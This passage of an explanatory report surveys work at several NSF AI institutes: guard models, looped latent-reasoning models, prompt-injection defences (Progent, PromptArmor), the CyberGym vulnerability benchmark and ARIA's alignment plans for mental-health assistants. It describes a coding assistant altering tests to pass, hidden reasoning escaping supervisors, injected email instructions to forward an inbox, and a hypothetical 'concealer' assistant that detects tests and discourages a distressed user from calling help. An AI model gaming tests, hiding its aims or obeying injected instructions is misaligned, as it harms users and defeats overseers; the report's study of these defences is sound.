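| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, the model that DynaGuard started from | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| GuardReasoner, without written reasoning | 51.1 | 75.1 |
| GuardReasoner, with written reasoning | 22.0 | 81.5 |
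| WildGuard | 20.9 | 80.0 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

DynaGuard did about as well as the best specialised guards on ordinary safety tests and far better on custom rules. It is small enough for a hospital or bank to run on its own computers, and it can explain which rule a reply broke. When another model used these explanations to revise its answers, the share of instructions it followed in a standard test rose from 57.3 to 63.8 percent, while three other guards brought no improvement.

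The same team wrote DynaGuard's training data and the test, which gives it some advantage. Its lead over GPT-4o-mini is only three points, and GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even then. A score of 73 also leaves many errors. For example, a guard would get that score if it missed 27 percent of violations and 27 percent of its alarms were false. That may be acceptable when the guard is checking for unauthorised discounts, but not when it is checking for instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

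A guard might also rely on cues that usually accompany violations instead of applying the rules. To address this, *SingGuard*, a guard model from 2026, is trained to judge the same content under different rules, so the correct answer changes with the rules. The DynaBench test does roughly the reverse, pairing a policy with conversations that follow it and others that break it. A buyer could check DynaGuard for this weakness by reversing one rule and seeing whether the verdict changes.

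### A model that reasons without words

None of the four credited papers is mainly about making models more capable, and goldfish training slightly slows learning. The group's clearest capability project is *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025). Six of its nine authors also worked on the goldfish paper, but the latent reasoning paper's link to the award is unconfirmed.

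Most reasoning models improve their answers by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can instead do this work in its internal numbers before it writes the next token. The first layers turn the text into numbers, e. A middle block then updates a hidden state, s, again and again:

new s = R(e, old s)

R is the calculation the middle block performs. The state starts random, and the original text goes into every round, which keeps the process stable. The last layers turn the final state into a prediction. The model has eight layers, four in the middle block and two at each end, but 32 rounds through the middle block give it an effective depth of 132 layers. The number of rounds varied at random during training, so users can choose more rounds for harder problems.

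The team trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens, using a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Extra rounds improved its results on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically, up to the amount of computation a 50-billion-parameter model would use. Scores on school mathematics problems benefited from many rounds, while scores on easier science questions levelled off sooner.

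This matters for safety because people can read a chain of thought. If a coding assistant writes that it will alter the tests so that its faulty program passes, a supervisor can stop it, but the supervisor would have no comparable text to read if the model planned this in its hidden state. The researchers saw an advantage in hidden reasoning because it might capture kinds of thought that are hard to put into words, but a supervisor would also find those kinds the hardest to check.

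Losing the written steps matters less if they don't reflect how a model reached its answer. Researchers can also study hidden states to some extent. Geiping and colleagues released their model, code and training data, and found that the hidden state moves in loops when the model works with numbers. An observer may be able to infer from such a pattern what kind of problem the model is working on, but not whether it plans to cheat.

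Delays and memory demands may limit the use of such models. Geiping and his co-authors expected them to need less memory than models that write long chains of thought. *LoopCoder-v2*, a 2026 paper on looped models, notes that each extra round adds delay and, in standard software, increases memory use. The memory advantage therefore depends on whether the software can reuse stored results between rounds, as the 2025 model could.

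## What did the cybersecurity institute, ACTION, produce?

One of ACTION's AI agents might close a network connection, repair a faulty program or alert a human analyst. Researchers can use such agents to protect computers, for example to search a web server's code for flaws. They can also work on protecting the agents themselves, for example against an email with hidden instructions for any AI that reads it. An institute that builds security agents needs both kinds of research, because an agent guarding a network has to read data that attackers wrote.

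### The plan and the publications

Security companies already use AI, but mostly to automate single tasks. The ACTION Institute wants agents that work with human analysts through every stage of an attack and keep learning as they go. Its plan has four lines of basic AI research: giving agents lasting knowledge of computer security, helping them work with people, helping them work with each other when an adversary may be interfering, and using game theory to predict and deceive attackers. Another four lines apply the combined result, which the institute calls an "AI stack", to finding weaknesses, detecting intrusions, identifying the attackers, and responding and recovering.

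Fernandez, writing for UC Santa Barbara, describes the kind of attack the founders had in mind. Intruders hide a flaw in software used by a city's water and power systems, then spread in small steps that each look like a glitch. ACTION's agents would look for the flaw in advance, connect the odd events, identify the attackers and help restore service. An agent would set out the risks and benefits of each possible response, and an analyst would then choose among them. João Hespanha, an engineer at Santa Barbara, added that agents must also consider how others will react, because a defence against one attack can create an opening for another.

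The research so far covers some parts of the institute's plan more than others. ACTION's *Knowledge Transfer* page lists 30 papers from July to November 2024. Judging by their titles, about a dozen concern attacks on AI models or defences against them, about nine concern the security of computers, networks or robots, and none is clearly about restoring service after an attack. The large share of papers on AI models is surprising, since NSF had warned applicants against making adversarial machine learning their main subject.

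The list is only a rough guide to what the award paid for. An earlier part includes papers from 2020, three years before the award began, and a paper on tracking stock-market indexes. The list seems to include what the institute's members published, regardless of who funded the work.

### Testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*DecodingTrust* (2023) is the best-known study of AI trustworthiness by researchers connected with ACTION. It tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight subjects: toxic language, stereotypes, hostile inputs, unfamiliar inputs, misleading examples in the prompt, privacy, ethics and fairness. For many of these, the researchers compared how a model behaved under ordinary instructions and under instructions written to mislead it.

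The probability of toxic output stayed below 32 percent with ordinary instructions, even on prompts chosen to provoke it, but rose to almost 100 percent with hostile instructions. The models could also reveal email addresses from their training data, and did so about 100 times as often when the researchers supplied the right email domain. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but hostile instructions misled it more easily. The researchers suggested this was because GPT-4 followed instructions more precisely.

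These figures are a poor guide to the models of 2026, since OpenAI has replaced both versions many times. The method remains more useful, because a developer who tests a model only with polite requests will still overestimate its safety, and comparing its behavior under ordinary and hostile instructions shows by how much.

The study's link to the ACTION award is unconfirmed, but ACTION lists a 2024 successor, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, which examines how shrinking a model to make it cheaper to run affects its trustworthiness. Bo Li and Dawn Song worked on both studies. ACTION also lists HarmBench, a standard test of how well models refuse harmful requests under automated attack.

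### Limiting what an agent may do

An agent that follows instructions precisely is at risk whenever it reads something a stranger wrote. If a web page contains the sentence "Send the user's files to this address", the agent may treat it as a request from its user. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Better training can make an agent less likely to obey such instructions, but can't guarantee that the agent will always ignore them.

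*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a separate program between the agent and its tools, such as email or a payment service. The program blocks any action that a list of permissions doesn't allow. A language model writes the list from the user's request and proposes changes as the task goes on. The table follows an example from the paper, in which a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says.

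| Step | What the agent does | What happens to its permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives the request | It may only search for that email |
| 1 | Finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace messaging service | It needs to read emails, look up a Slack name and post a message. Someone has to approve these additions |
| 2 | Looks up the user's Slack name | It may now post only to that name. This takes effect automatically |
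| 3 | Reads 20 emails, one of which tells it to forward the inbox to a stranger | If the language model is fooled and proposes permission to send email, someone has to approve it, and refuses |
| 4 | Tries to forward the inbox | The program blocks the action and returns an error message |
| 5 | Posts the summary | The list allows this |

The crucial part is telling a safe change from a risky one without asking a language model. If A(P) is the set of all actions that a list P allows, a new list P′ takes effect automatically only when:

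A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new list must not allow anything that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can be met, checks for exceptions. Suppose the agent may make payments of up to $50. If the proposed limit is $30, the solver finds no exception, so the change goes through. If the proposed limit is $80, a $60 payment is an exception, so the change needs approval. However badly an attacker misleads the language model, the agent can't gain new permissions unless someone or something approves them.

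Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while reading data where attackers have hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time against an undefended agent using GPT-4o and 1.0 percent of the time with Progent, and the agent remained about as useful. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

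The guarantee contributed nothing to these figures, because the researchers simulated a careless user by setting the system to approve every new permission automatically. The improvement therefore came from the language model, which usually wrote sensible permissions. Its first list, with no later changes, cut the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first list and every request for more permissions, the rate fell to zero, and only 6 percent of the changes needed approval. Someone using the agent at work might read the requests less carefully than a reviewer in an experiment.

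Deciding what to approve is also harder than it looks in the example. The legitimate request in step 1 and the malicious one in step 3 both came from an email, so the approver has to judge what the task requires. Refusing all new permissions would stop the attack but also prevent the agent from posting the summary.

The system can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions. A hidden instruction could make the Slack summary false, or persuade a shopping agent to favour one seller's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same problem with text and adds that people make mistakes when they write permissions by hand. It also warns that hostile data could cause an update to loosen the rules. That warning seems to concern an earlier version of Progent, since the solver now catches such updates. This helps only if the approver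 sometimes rejects them.

Some newer models resist these attacks well even without added defenses. In the same tests, 6.8 percent of attacks succeeded against undefended agents using Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 39.9 percent against those using GPT-4o. *DecodingTrust* had suggested that models become easier to mislead as they get better at following instructions. The AgentDojo tests used different attacks, but their results suggest that developers can train a capable model to be more selective about whose instructions it follows. Adding Progent lowered the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4 further, to 0.5 percent.

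### Finding the hidden instructions

Another approach is to remove hostile instructions before the agent reads them. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a general-purpose language model to search the incoming data for them and delete any it finds, so the agent can carry on with the user's task. The choice of model made a large difference. In the table, a false alarm is harmless text that the detector flagged, and a miss is an attack it let through.

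| Detector | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% |
| A small classifier trained for the job | 28.41% | 22.03% |
| DataSentinel, another trained detector | Not given | 48.78% |

With o4-mini as the detector, agents completed 76 percent of their tasks while under attack, compared with 64 percent without a defence. Progent's researchers had also found that small trained detectors did badly on AgentDojo, probably because its attacks differed from those in their training data. General-purpose models such as o4-mini are trained on a much wider range of text.

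A miss rate of 0.13 percent is an average over the attacks in one benchmark, but a real attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it gets through, then use the same wording against everyone with that detector. A company could use both Progent and PromptArmor, because Progent doesn't have to recognise the attack and PromptArmor can catch a hidden instruction that would only falsify a summary.

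Neither paper has a confirmed link to the ACTION award, but Progent is clearly connected to the institute's people. Its researchers include Berkeley and Santa Barbara faculty, and Song leads Berkeley's part of ACTION. The institute does list a related 2024 defence, Jatmo, by David Wagner's group at Berkeley. Jatmo trains a separate model for a single task, such as summarising reviews, so the model never learns to follow other instructions. It suits a company with one fixed task better than someone who wants a general assistant.

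### Finding flaws in software

The clearest case of ACTION-funded work is *CyberGym*, a benchmark by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), who credit the institute's award with partial support in their funding note. They collected 1,507 security flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in 188 open-source projects, including widely used encryption and video software. The projects' developers had already fixed all the flaws.

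In the main test, an agent receives the old version of a program and a short description of the flaw. The typical description is 24 words long, and the typical program has about 390,000 lines of code. The agent must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can try repeatedly. It succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. The researchers can therefore score every attempt by running both versions, without a person or another model judging the answer. Earlier research found that human experts take about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

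Scores rose quickly even before the paper was published. An early version of *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported a best result of 11.9 percent, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the published version, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 17.9 percent. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7 percent with minimal reasoning and 22.0 percent with more time to reason. Models built for ordinary programming tasks scored 2 percent or less, so skill at fixing everyday bugs did not carry over to security.

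Agents did best when a very short input was enough to solve the task. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55 percent of the tasks with known solutions under 10 bytes, but only about 10 percent of those with solutions over 100 bytes, which make up two-thirds of the benchmark. Memory of published flaws doesn't seem to explain the successes. The four models that Wang and colleagues checked did about as well on flaws disclosed after their training data ended as on earlier ones, though the samples were small.

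Some of the agents' inputs also crashed the repaired versions. The researchers investigated these crashes and found 18 incomplete repairs and nine previously unreported flaws. They then had agents search the current versions of 431 projects without any description to guide them. GPT-4.1 found seven new flaws and GPT-5 found 22. Four of these were found by both models, so the total, including the earlier nine, was 34. Those nine had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days.

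CyberGym covers errors in how programs use memory, mostly in C and C++. These errors are common and serious, but a program without them can still have other security flaws, such as letting customers see each other's bank statements. The benchmark also stops once the agent has triggered the flaw, so it does not test whether the agent could fix it.

### Repairing flaws in a competition

The AI Cyber Challenge also tested repair. DARPA ran it to encourage the development of systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. Nearly 40 teams entered, and ACTION Institute's *AIxCC Finalists* claims that two of the seven finalists had ties to the institute. Shellphish began at UC Santa Barbara and has ACTION's director, Giovanni Vigna, as an adviser. Team Atlanta includes doctoral students of Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech, one of ACTION's lead researchers.

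Team Atlanta won the final in August 2025, and Shellphish finished outside the top three. Shellphish's system, ARTIPHISHELL, divided the work among more than 60 specialised agents. According to the UCSB College of Engineering, it was the only system in the semifinal to repair one of the flaws in nginx, a widely used web server.

For the final, organisers had planted flaws in real programs. The ACTION Institute reports that the seven systems together found 77 percent of these, plus 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. It says that a repair took 45 minutes on average and that finding and fixing a flaw cost about $152 on average, compared with weeks of work and thousands of dollars for human experts. These figures cover all seven systems, so they don't show how well Shellphish did.

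ACTION probably contributed ideas to ARTIPHISHELL and trained some of the people who built it, but a version of the system would very likely have existed without the institute. In its announcement, ACTION calls its research the "architectural blueprint" for ARTIPHISHELL, and Vigna calls the system a direct application of that research. But the Shellphish team dates from 2005, and Vigna has also described ARTIPHISHELL as a natural evolution of the system the team built for a DARPA contest in 2016. DARPA also paid each finalist $2 million for reaching the final, and Arizona State University, which supplied part of the team, is not among ACTION's partners in NSF's directory.

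All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open source, along with the competition's test programs, so others can build on the results. A startup plans to sell a version of ARTIPHISHELL.

### The frontier in 2026

AI companies' models have since far surpassed these results. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that models could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a network. In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. CyberGym tests a single step, triggering a flaw that someone has already described. The 22 percent success rate on that step fairly represented the models of 2025, but it is no longer evidence that agents struggle with security work.

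Most of the systems described here depend on companies' models, and ACTION doesn't build competing ones. Progent, PromptArmor and CyberGym all used versions of GPT. ACTION's researchers develop ways to test and restrain the models, and companies have adopted some of this work. By early 2026, the makers of Claude, Kimi and GLM were using CyberGym in their published reports on their models. According to ACTION's news page, when Meta and OpenAI launched new models, they cited two other benchmarks that ACTION researchers had helped build. One of these, JobBench, tests how well models do tasks that professionals said they would like AI to take over.

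The low scores of 2025 also prompted harder tests. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the whole process, from discovering a flaw to repairing it. *ExploitGym* (2026), which shares at least one researcher with CyberGym, tests whether agents can turn a known flaw into a working attack. AI companies gave feedback on its design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. Neither benchmark has a confirmed link to the ACTION award.

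### Who benefits from a public benchmark?

Defenders and attackers both start by finding a flaw and showing that it is real, so a model that scores high on CyberGym could help maintainers fix their software or help criminals break into it. The later benchmarks separate these uses more clearly, since one includes repair and the other measures attack. Measuring attack also helps with defense, because a company needs to know how well its model can attack before it can decide which safeguards to add.

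Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give several reasons for publishing. All the flaws in the benchmark were already public, and developers had fixed each one at least three months before the researchers added it. The researchers reported the new flaws privately, and they withhold the inputs that trigger them until a fix is available or 90 days have passed. They also point out that security testers have long used automated tools that attackers can use too, and argue that making agents safer requires reliable measurements of what they can do.

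The precautions deal well with the most direct danger, that someone will copy an attack from the benchmark. They do less for people who haven't updated their software, since a flaw that developers fixed three months ago may still be present on thousands of machines. In one of CyberGym's easier settings, agents receive the fix and a crash report along with the description of the flaw. GPT-4.1 succeeded 17.1 percent of the time in this setting, compared with 9.4 percent from the description alone. The researchers included it because attackers already study fixes to find the flaws in older versions. Defenders can use the result to judge how quickly to install updates.

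Developers can also use a public benchmark for training. CyberGym has more than 1,500 realistic tasks with automatic scoring, so a model could be trained on them through trial and error. Keeping the tasks private would make that harder, but then outside researchers could not check a company's claims about its model. A compromise would be to publish the method and some of the tasks and keep the rest for independent testers.

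Wang and colleagues also found the low scores somewhat reassuring, and said they showed the need for more research into safe and effective agents. Those scores are less reassuring now, but the case for measuring what models can do has become stronger, because the public has more reason to want independent tests of models that can do real damage.

The case for publishing depends most on whether developers can fix flaws as quickly as they are found. When the paper came out, developers had fixed 10 of the 34 new flaws. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and if a model finds flaws faster than they can fix them, users may be worse off for a while, even if everyone who runs the model means well. Agents that also write good fixes would help, but maintainers would still have to check each fix, and users would still have to install it.

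## What is the 2025 institute on AI assistants, ARIA, doing about alignment?

ARIA studies interactions between an assistant and its own user, whereas ACTION's researchers mostly defend AI agents against outsiders. An assistant can harm its user without any attacker being involved, for example just by agreeing with someone who is frightened.

NSF announced ARIA on 29 July 2025, with $20 million over five years. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University leads it with co-director Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown computer scientist who helped draft the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. According to Brown, the institute's collaborators beyond its university partners include Google, the National Institutes of Health and the Addiction Policy Forum.

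NSF probably chose ARIA under the theme "Strengthening AI", though its announcement doesn't name the theme. HigherGov lists the award under the 2023 solicitation, and ARIA's three research pillars (grounding, instructibility and alignment) are the goals that the theme required. Capital One had agreed to help pay for an award in that theme, and NSF AIVO names the company as ARIA's co-funder. ARIA appears to be the only new institute funded under the theme, though NSF doesn't say whether the theme also covered any of the second awards it made to older institutes the same day it chose ARIA.

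Full proposals were due in May 2024, so the team waited about 14 months for the announcement. Pavlick called NSF's response "very delayed" in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown awarded $20 million to lead artificial intelligence research institute* (2025) and attributed the delay to uncertainty at the agency.

### What the institute plans to build and measure

Pavlick has described one possible product, an assistant that reads smartwatch data and nudges the wearer toward healthier behavior. Dartmouth researchers will lead the work on devices and wearable sensors, according to Dartmouth News' *Dartmouth Joins New National Center on AI and Mental Health* (2025).

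If a man recovering from alcohol addiction wears such a watch and his heart rate jumps at six on a Friday evening, he may be climbing stairs, arguing with his brother or standing outside a bar. In practice, grounding requires the assistant to judge which is likely and to predict the effect of its own message, since a reminder about drinking could set off the craving it was meant to prevent. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, Dartmouth's part of ARIA, says the institute will develop models that learn efficiently and represent causes and effects.

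An instructible assistant should stop messaging a user at work when he tells it to. ARIA plans to study how people interact with AI and to find ways of describing what goes on inside a model so that people can see why it gave a piece of advice. It also plans to define alignment, turn the definitions into experiments, and develop measures that work in "complex ethical and social contexts". Venkatasubramanian currently researches alignment, and his earlier work on algorithms started from the views of the people they affect. A computer scientist and a law professor lead the New Mexico team that will build and evaluate systems, according to the University of New Mexico's *UNM joins Brown University in national institute* (2025).

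These plans were still broad when the team met in Providence in November 2025. Pavlick said the group had probably 40 themes to choose from and wanted about five. Themes presented at the meeting included interpretability (understanding how a system arrives at its responses), adaptability to different users and situations, and participatory design (Brown University, 2025).

The researchers also discussed rating the trustworthiness of mental-health systems in the style of Consumer Reports, the American magazine that tests household products. This is the most concrete output ARIA has proposed, and it would be useful to a clinic choosing between two products. But accurate ratings would be hard to produce because the worst failures are rare. If testers hold 1,000 conversations with an assistant and see no dangerous reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95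 percent confidence. At that rate, an assistant that had a million such conversations could give about 3,000 dangerous replies. A rating could also quickly become outdated if the company changed the underlying model.

A rating would also need to be independent. Pavlick is also a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Google is one of ARIA's collaborators. These ties give the institute access and expertise, but if it rates Google's assistants, outsiders should be able to repeat the tests.

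Pavlick said ARIA would ask "what systems should even be built and which should not". Michael Frank, a Brown neuroscientist on the team, told the student newspaper that the aim is to assist human therapists, not replace them.

### Why mental health is a demanding test

More than one in five Americans lives with a mood, anxiety or substance use disorder, and many can't get treatment because of cost, distance or stigma. People already turn to general chatbots instead. *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a forthcoming survey by Mitch Prinstein of the University of North Carolina. Over half of the more than 2,000 middle-school pupils surveyed, all in one state, used chatbots. Prinstein said that two to four children in every classroom would prefer a chatbot to a person their own age.

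In April 2025, a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. According to Brown Alumni Magazine (2025), his father discovered that ChatGPT had discouraged the boy from telling his parents about his distress and had offered to help him write a note. The family sued that August.

Designing an assistant for this setting is hard partly because distress can impair the judgement on which the design relies. A person who asks for a recipe can tell whether the dish was good, but someone in a severe depression may feel most understood by an assistant that agrees the situation is hopeless. Feedback about the person's welfare comes late or never, whereas AI2ES's forecasters could check a prediction the next day. The data are also among the most private that people have, which limits what researchers can collect and share.

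Careful instructions don't seem to solve this. In a Brown study led by Zainab Iftikhar, seven trained counsellors held self-counselling sessions with versions of GPT, Claude and Llama told to act as cognitive behavioral therapists. Three licensed psychologists then read the transcripts. According to bzh.life's *ChatGPT не відповідає етичним стандартам психотерапії* ("ChatGPT does not meet the ethical standards of psychotherapy"), a Ukrainian news report on the study, the team identified 15 risks in five groups: ignoring the person's circumstances, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, discrimination and mishandling of crises. Some replies reinforced users' false or harmful beliefs.

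The study's list of 15 risks doesn't show how often each occurs, and counsellors may not talk to a chatbot as patients would. The list could still serve as a first checklist for ARIA's ratings. The study came from a Brown center that Venkatasubramanian directs, but any link between the study and the ARIA award is unconfirmed.

### The first research to name the award

ARIA's award began in October 2025, and few papers can be traced to it yet. One of them, *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), reports a survey and lists ARIA and Google in its funding note. Pavlick is an author, along with researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the Artificiality Institute.

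In their survey, Wei and colleagues asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that didn't. The survey was unrelated to therapy. Of the 117 people who started it in August 2026, 52 finished, and 64 described at least one task.

People tended to disown work when they had only approved what the AI produced. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They felt the work was theirs when they had made the decisions, rewritten the text or rejected bad drafts. They also disowned results they couldn't understand. One respondent didn't feel responsible for code made with AI, and expected to be annoyed if it needed fixing.

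The most surprising result is that people were less sure they could have done a task without AI when they felt they owned it. Asked whether they could have, 42 percent answered "definitely yes" for the task they felt they owned and 63 percent for the one they didn't. For example, writers who couldn't draw were proud of picture books that AI had illustrated under their direction. The tasks people didn't feel they owned were more often routine emails and formatting.

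That contrast doesn't show that how people used AI caused the difference, because someone who never cared about an email may both delegate it and feel it isn't theirs. The sample is also small and, as the researchers acknowledge, biased toward well-educated, mostly white heavy users of AI who can afford it. With about 60 answers to each question, the real gap among such users could be anywhere from a few points to nearly 40. Wei and colleagues present the survey as a source of hypotheses to test, such as whether people feel more ownership if they can see a record of their own edits, rejections and decisions.

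The survey is relevant to alignment partly because it concerns an aspect of welfare that a satisfaction rating might miss. A person can be pleased with a finished report and still feel it isn't theirs. The survey also casts some doubt on human approval as a safeguard. People who approve work they don't understand may satisfy a rule requiring human involvement, but they are unlikely to notice when the AI has done something wrong.

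Two studies from before the award show how ARIA's leaders approach grounding. Pavlick and a colleague gave GPT-3, which was trained only on text, a few examples of what "left" means in a simple grid, and it then worked out what "right" means. This result is slightly at odds with Brown's claim, in its announcement of ARIA, that language models have no mental model of the world. In early 2025 Frank and Pavlick reported that people and AI systems both combine fast learning of new rules with slow learning through practice. An assistant needs both, since it should follow a user's correction at once without losing what it learned in training.

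### An assistant that pleases a distressed user

In a hypothetical case, a woman who has barely slept for a week tells her assistant that her colleagues are secretly reading her messages, and she wants it to agree. The table shows three assistants that might answer her.

| Assistant | What drives it | Reply when clinicians test it | Reply to her at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleaser | Training on users' ratings, which rewarded agreement | Agrees with her | Agrees with her |
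| Helper | Her interests | Takes her fear seriously without confirming it, and suggests she call her sister or a doctor | The same |
| Concealer | An aim of its own, to keep people talking, and an ability to recognise tests | The same as the helper | Agrees with her, and discourages her from calling anyone |

ARIA's plans are well suited to correcting an assistant that tells users what they want to hear. Clinicians can read its transcripts, see the problem and help to retrain it. Deciding what the assistant should say instead is harder. NSF's definition requires a system to fit the truth, society's expectations and people's intentions. But when a user fears that her employer is reading her messages, the assistant doesn't know whether she is right, because some employers do, and her intention at that moment is to have her fear confirmed.

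Instructibility can make things worse. If she says "stop telling me to see a doctor", an assistant that obeys ordinary users will stop when she most needs the advice. One solution is to give more weight to instructions she gave when she was well, such as "if I stop sleeping and start talking about being watched, urge me to call my sister". Some psychiatric patients already leave such instructions for their doctors. But then the assistant has to decide when she is ill, and it could wrongly overrule a healthy woman with a real complaint about her employer. ARIA's philosophers and lawyers are as relevant to that decision as its programmers.

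A capable system might also pursue aims of its own and hide them, as the concealer does. It harms the woman in much the same way as the pleaser does, and developers could produce either one by rewarding long conversations. If ARIA finds a good measure of users' welfare and companies train on it, they would be less likely to create an assistant with the wrong aims.

The two problems differ when the clinicians run their test. An assistant that hides its aims gives the same answers as one that is trying to help, so it passes. If the clinicians do catch it once and retrain it, it may learn only what testers look for. Asking it to explain itself won't help either, because it can give a reassuring but false explanation. Pavlick wants assistants to be open about their reasons "in order to build trust with the user", but an explanation should raise trust only if it is true.

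Roman Feiman, a Brown cognitive scientist on the team, includes staying controllable among the requirements for a better assistant, but none of ARIA's published plans mentions studying hidden aims in assistants. There is a reasonable case for that choice, because the harms reported so far are happening to people now and can be explained by assistants that are too eager to please, without any hidden aim.

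The case against it comes from ARIA's own plans for grounding. Pavlick says an assistant needs a strong understanding of the person it is talking to and of how its behavior affects the world. Those abilities would make a helper much better at calming the woman down, but a concealer could use them to tell a clinician from a patient and to find the words that would keep the woman from calling her sister. Checking for hidden aims therefore becomes more important as grounding improves.

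Some of ARIA's other work could help with that. Interpretability researchers might find signs inside a model that it treats tests differently from real conversations, without relying on its descriptions of itself. Researchers could also use the wearable sensors, if users agreed to share their data, to compare users' sleep over several months with predictions from the assistant's test results. Poor sleep could have many other causes, so they would need a comparison group of similar people who didn't use the assistant. Even then, they could detect only an aim the assistant was already acting on, not one it would act on only when it had a better opportunity.

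## What has happened to the institutes' money and mandates since 2025?

NSF's awards to TRAILS, ACTION and ARIA appear to be running as planned, but in 2025 the agency declined to give AI2ES a second five-year term.

| Institute | Money committed, at last count | Latest sign of activity | End of term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2ES | About $20 million, the whole first award | Spending what remained in an extra year | 2025, plus one year |
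| TRAILS | $17.19 million (September 2025) | New seed grants in August 2026 | May 2028 |
| ACTION | $8.28 million (August 2024) | Website still presented it as an NSF institute in June 2026 | May 2028 |
| ARIA | $4 million (at the start) | Survey in August 2026 that credits the award | September 2030 |

ARIA depends most on future budgets. If NSF stopped adding money, ARIA could lose up to $16 million, while TRAILS would lose about $2.8 million of its planned $20 million. ACTION's figure is too old for the same calculation.

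Some public pages about the institutes' funding are misleading. In July 2026 a project page from Maryland's College of Information still listed the TRAILS award as $7.6 million. That figure is outdated and does not reflect a cut, since HigherGov's copy of the federal record already showed the higher total ten months earlier. In March 2026 NSF AIVO listed ACTION as funded by NSF, but it also listed AI2ES, so the list is weak evidence that an institute's future is secure.

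### Why did AI2ES lose its second term?

Amy McGovern, the director of AI2ES, learned by email in June 2025 that NSF would not renew the institute's funding, according to *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project* (Riddle, 2025). The institute had expected another $20 million over five years. Alan Gerard, a retired government meteorologist, made the decision public that September in Balanced Weather's *NSF terminates funding for its main meteorology focused AI institute*. NSF cancelled no existing award, so "terminates" is too strong.

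Three other institutes from the 2020 round received second awards in July 2025. Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026) reports that the physics institute led by MIT, also from 2020, received a second award of about $24.9 million in June 2026, and that an optimization institute led by Georgia Tech then received $20 million. Granted sells grant-writing software, and it wrongly counts the optimization institute, which dates from 2021, among the original seven. If its report on the physics institute is right, AI2ES is the only one of the five institutes NSF funded in 2020 without a second award.

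The White House's Office of Management and Budget gave a political reason, telling NPR that the program had "wasted taxpayer funds to place climate change hysteria in AI models". That poorly describes most of the institute's work, which concerned forecasting hail, thunderstorms, fog and cold water hours or days ahead. Some papers did use climate data, but the best known of them tested methods for explaining neural networks and made no claim about global warming. The budget office defended the decision after it was made, in answer to a reporter's question, so its statement does not establish who made the decision or why.

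NSF gave no specific reason. A spokesperson praised the early institutes and said that more awards "remain possible, subject to appropriations", according to FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*. Kevin Johnson, who had recently left his job at NSF, told NPR that he didn't know the reason, but that it looked like preparation for a smaller budget. The president had proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half, and Johnson said program officers had begun to spend less in response. Congress had not yet made that cut. The law that funded the government until the end of September 2025 kept funding stable for most science agencies, according to Rutgers' *AI Environment Energy Landscape Update Spring 2025* (2025).

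Fear of a smaller budget could explain why NSF renewed fewer institutes, but not why it passed over AI2ES. Weeks after the email to McGovern, NSF announced $100 million for other institutes. Reviewers may have preferred the other proposals. According to Granted, outside experts review each request for a second term and may see the institute's annual evaluations. NSF had praised AI2ES's work with forecasters in its article on the program's early results, but that praise is little evidence of how the institute's plan for the next five years compared with its rivals'. The reviews would help settle the question, but NSF keeps them confidential.

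### What the critics say was lost

McGovern told FedScoop that the decision "destroys AI2ES". She argued that large grants, unlike smaller awards to one or two researchers, bring together people who would otherwise never work together. In her February slides, she wrote that work on trustworthy AI for weather "will continue in many ways" and proposed a new center with several agencies and sectors (McGovern, 2026). The two statements can both be true, because a computer scientist in Oklahoma can win a grant to improve a hail model, but that grant is unlikely to pay for a social scientist in Colorado to interview forecasters about it.

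Critics can document the loss of training better than any other loss. Gerard counted more than 130 peer-reviewed papers and 75 students in the institute's first five years. At Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, Philippe Tissot said the award had supported about 50 students, including ten from a community college. These figures describe what the institute did, and some of the students would have found other support without it.

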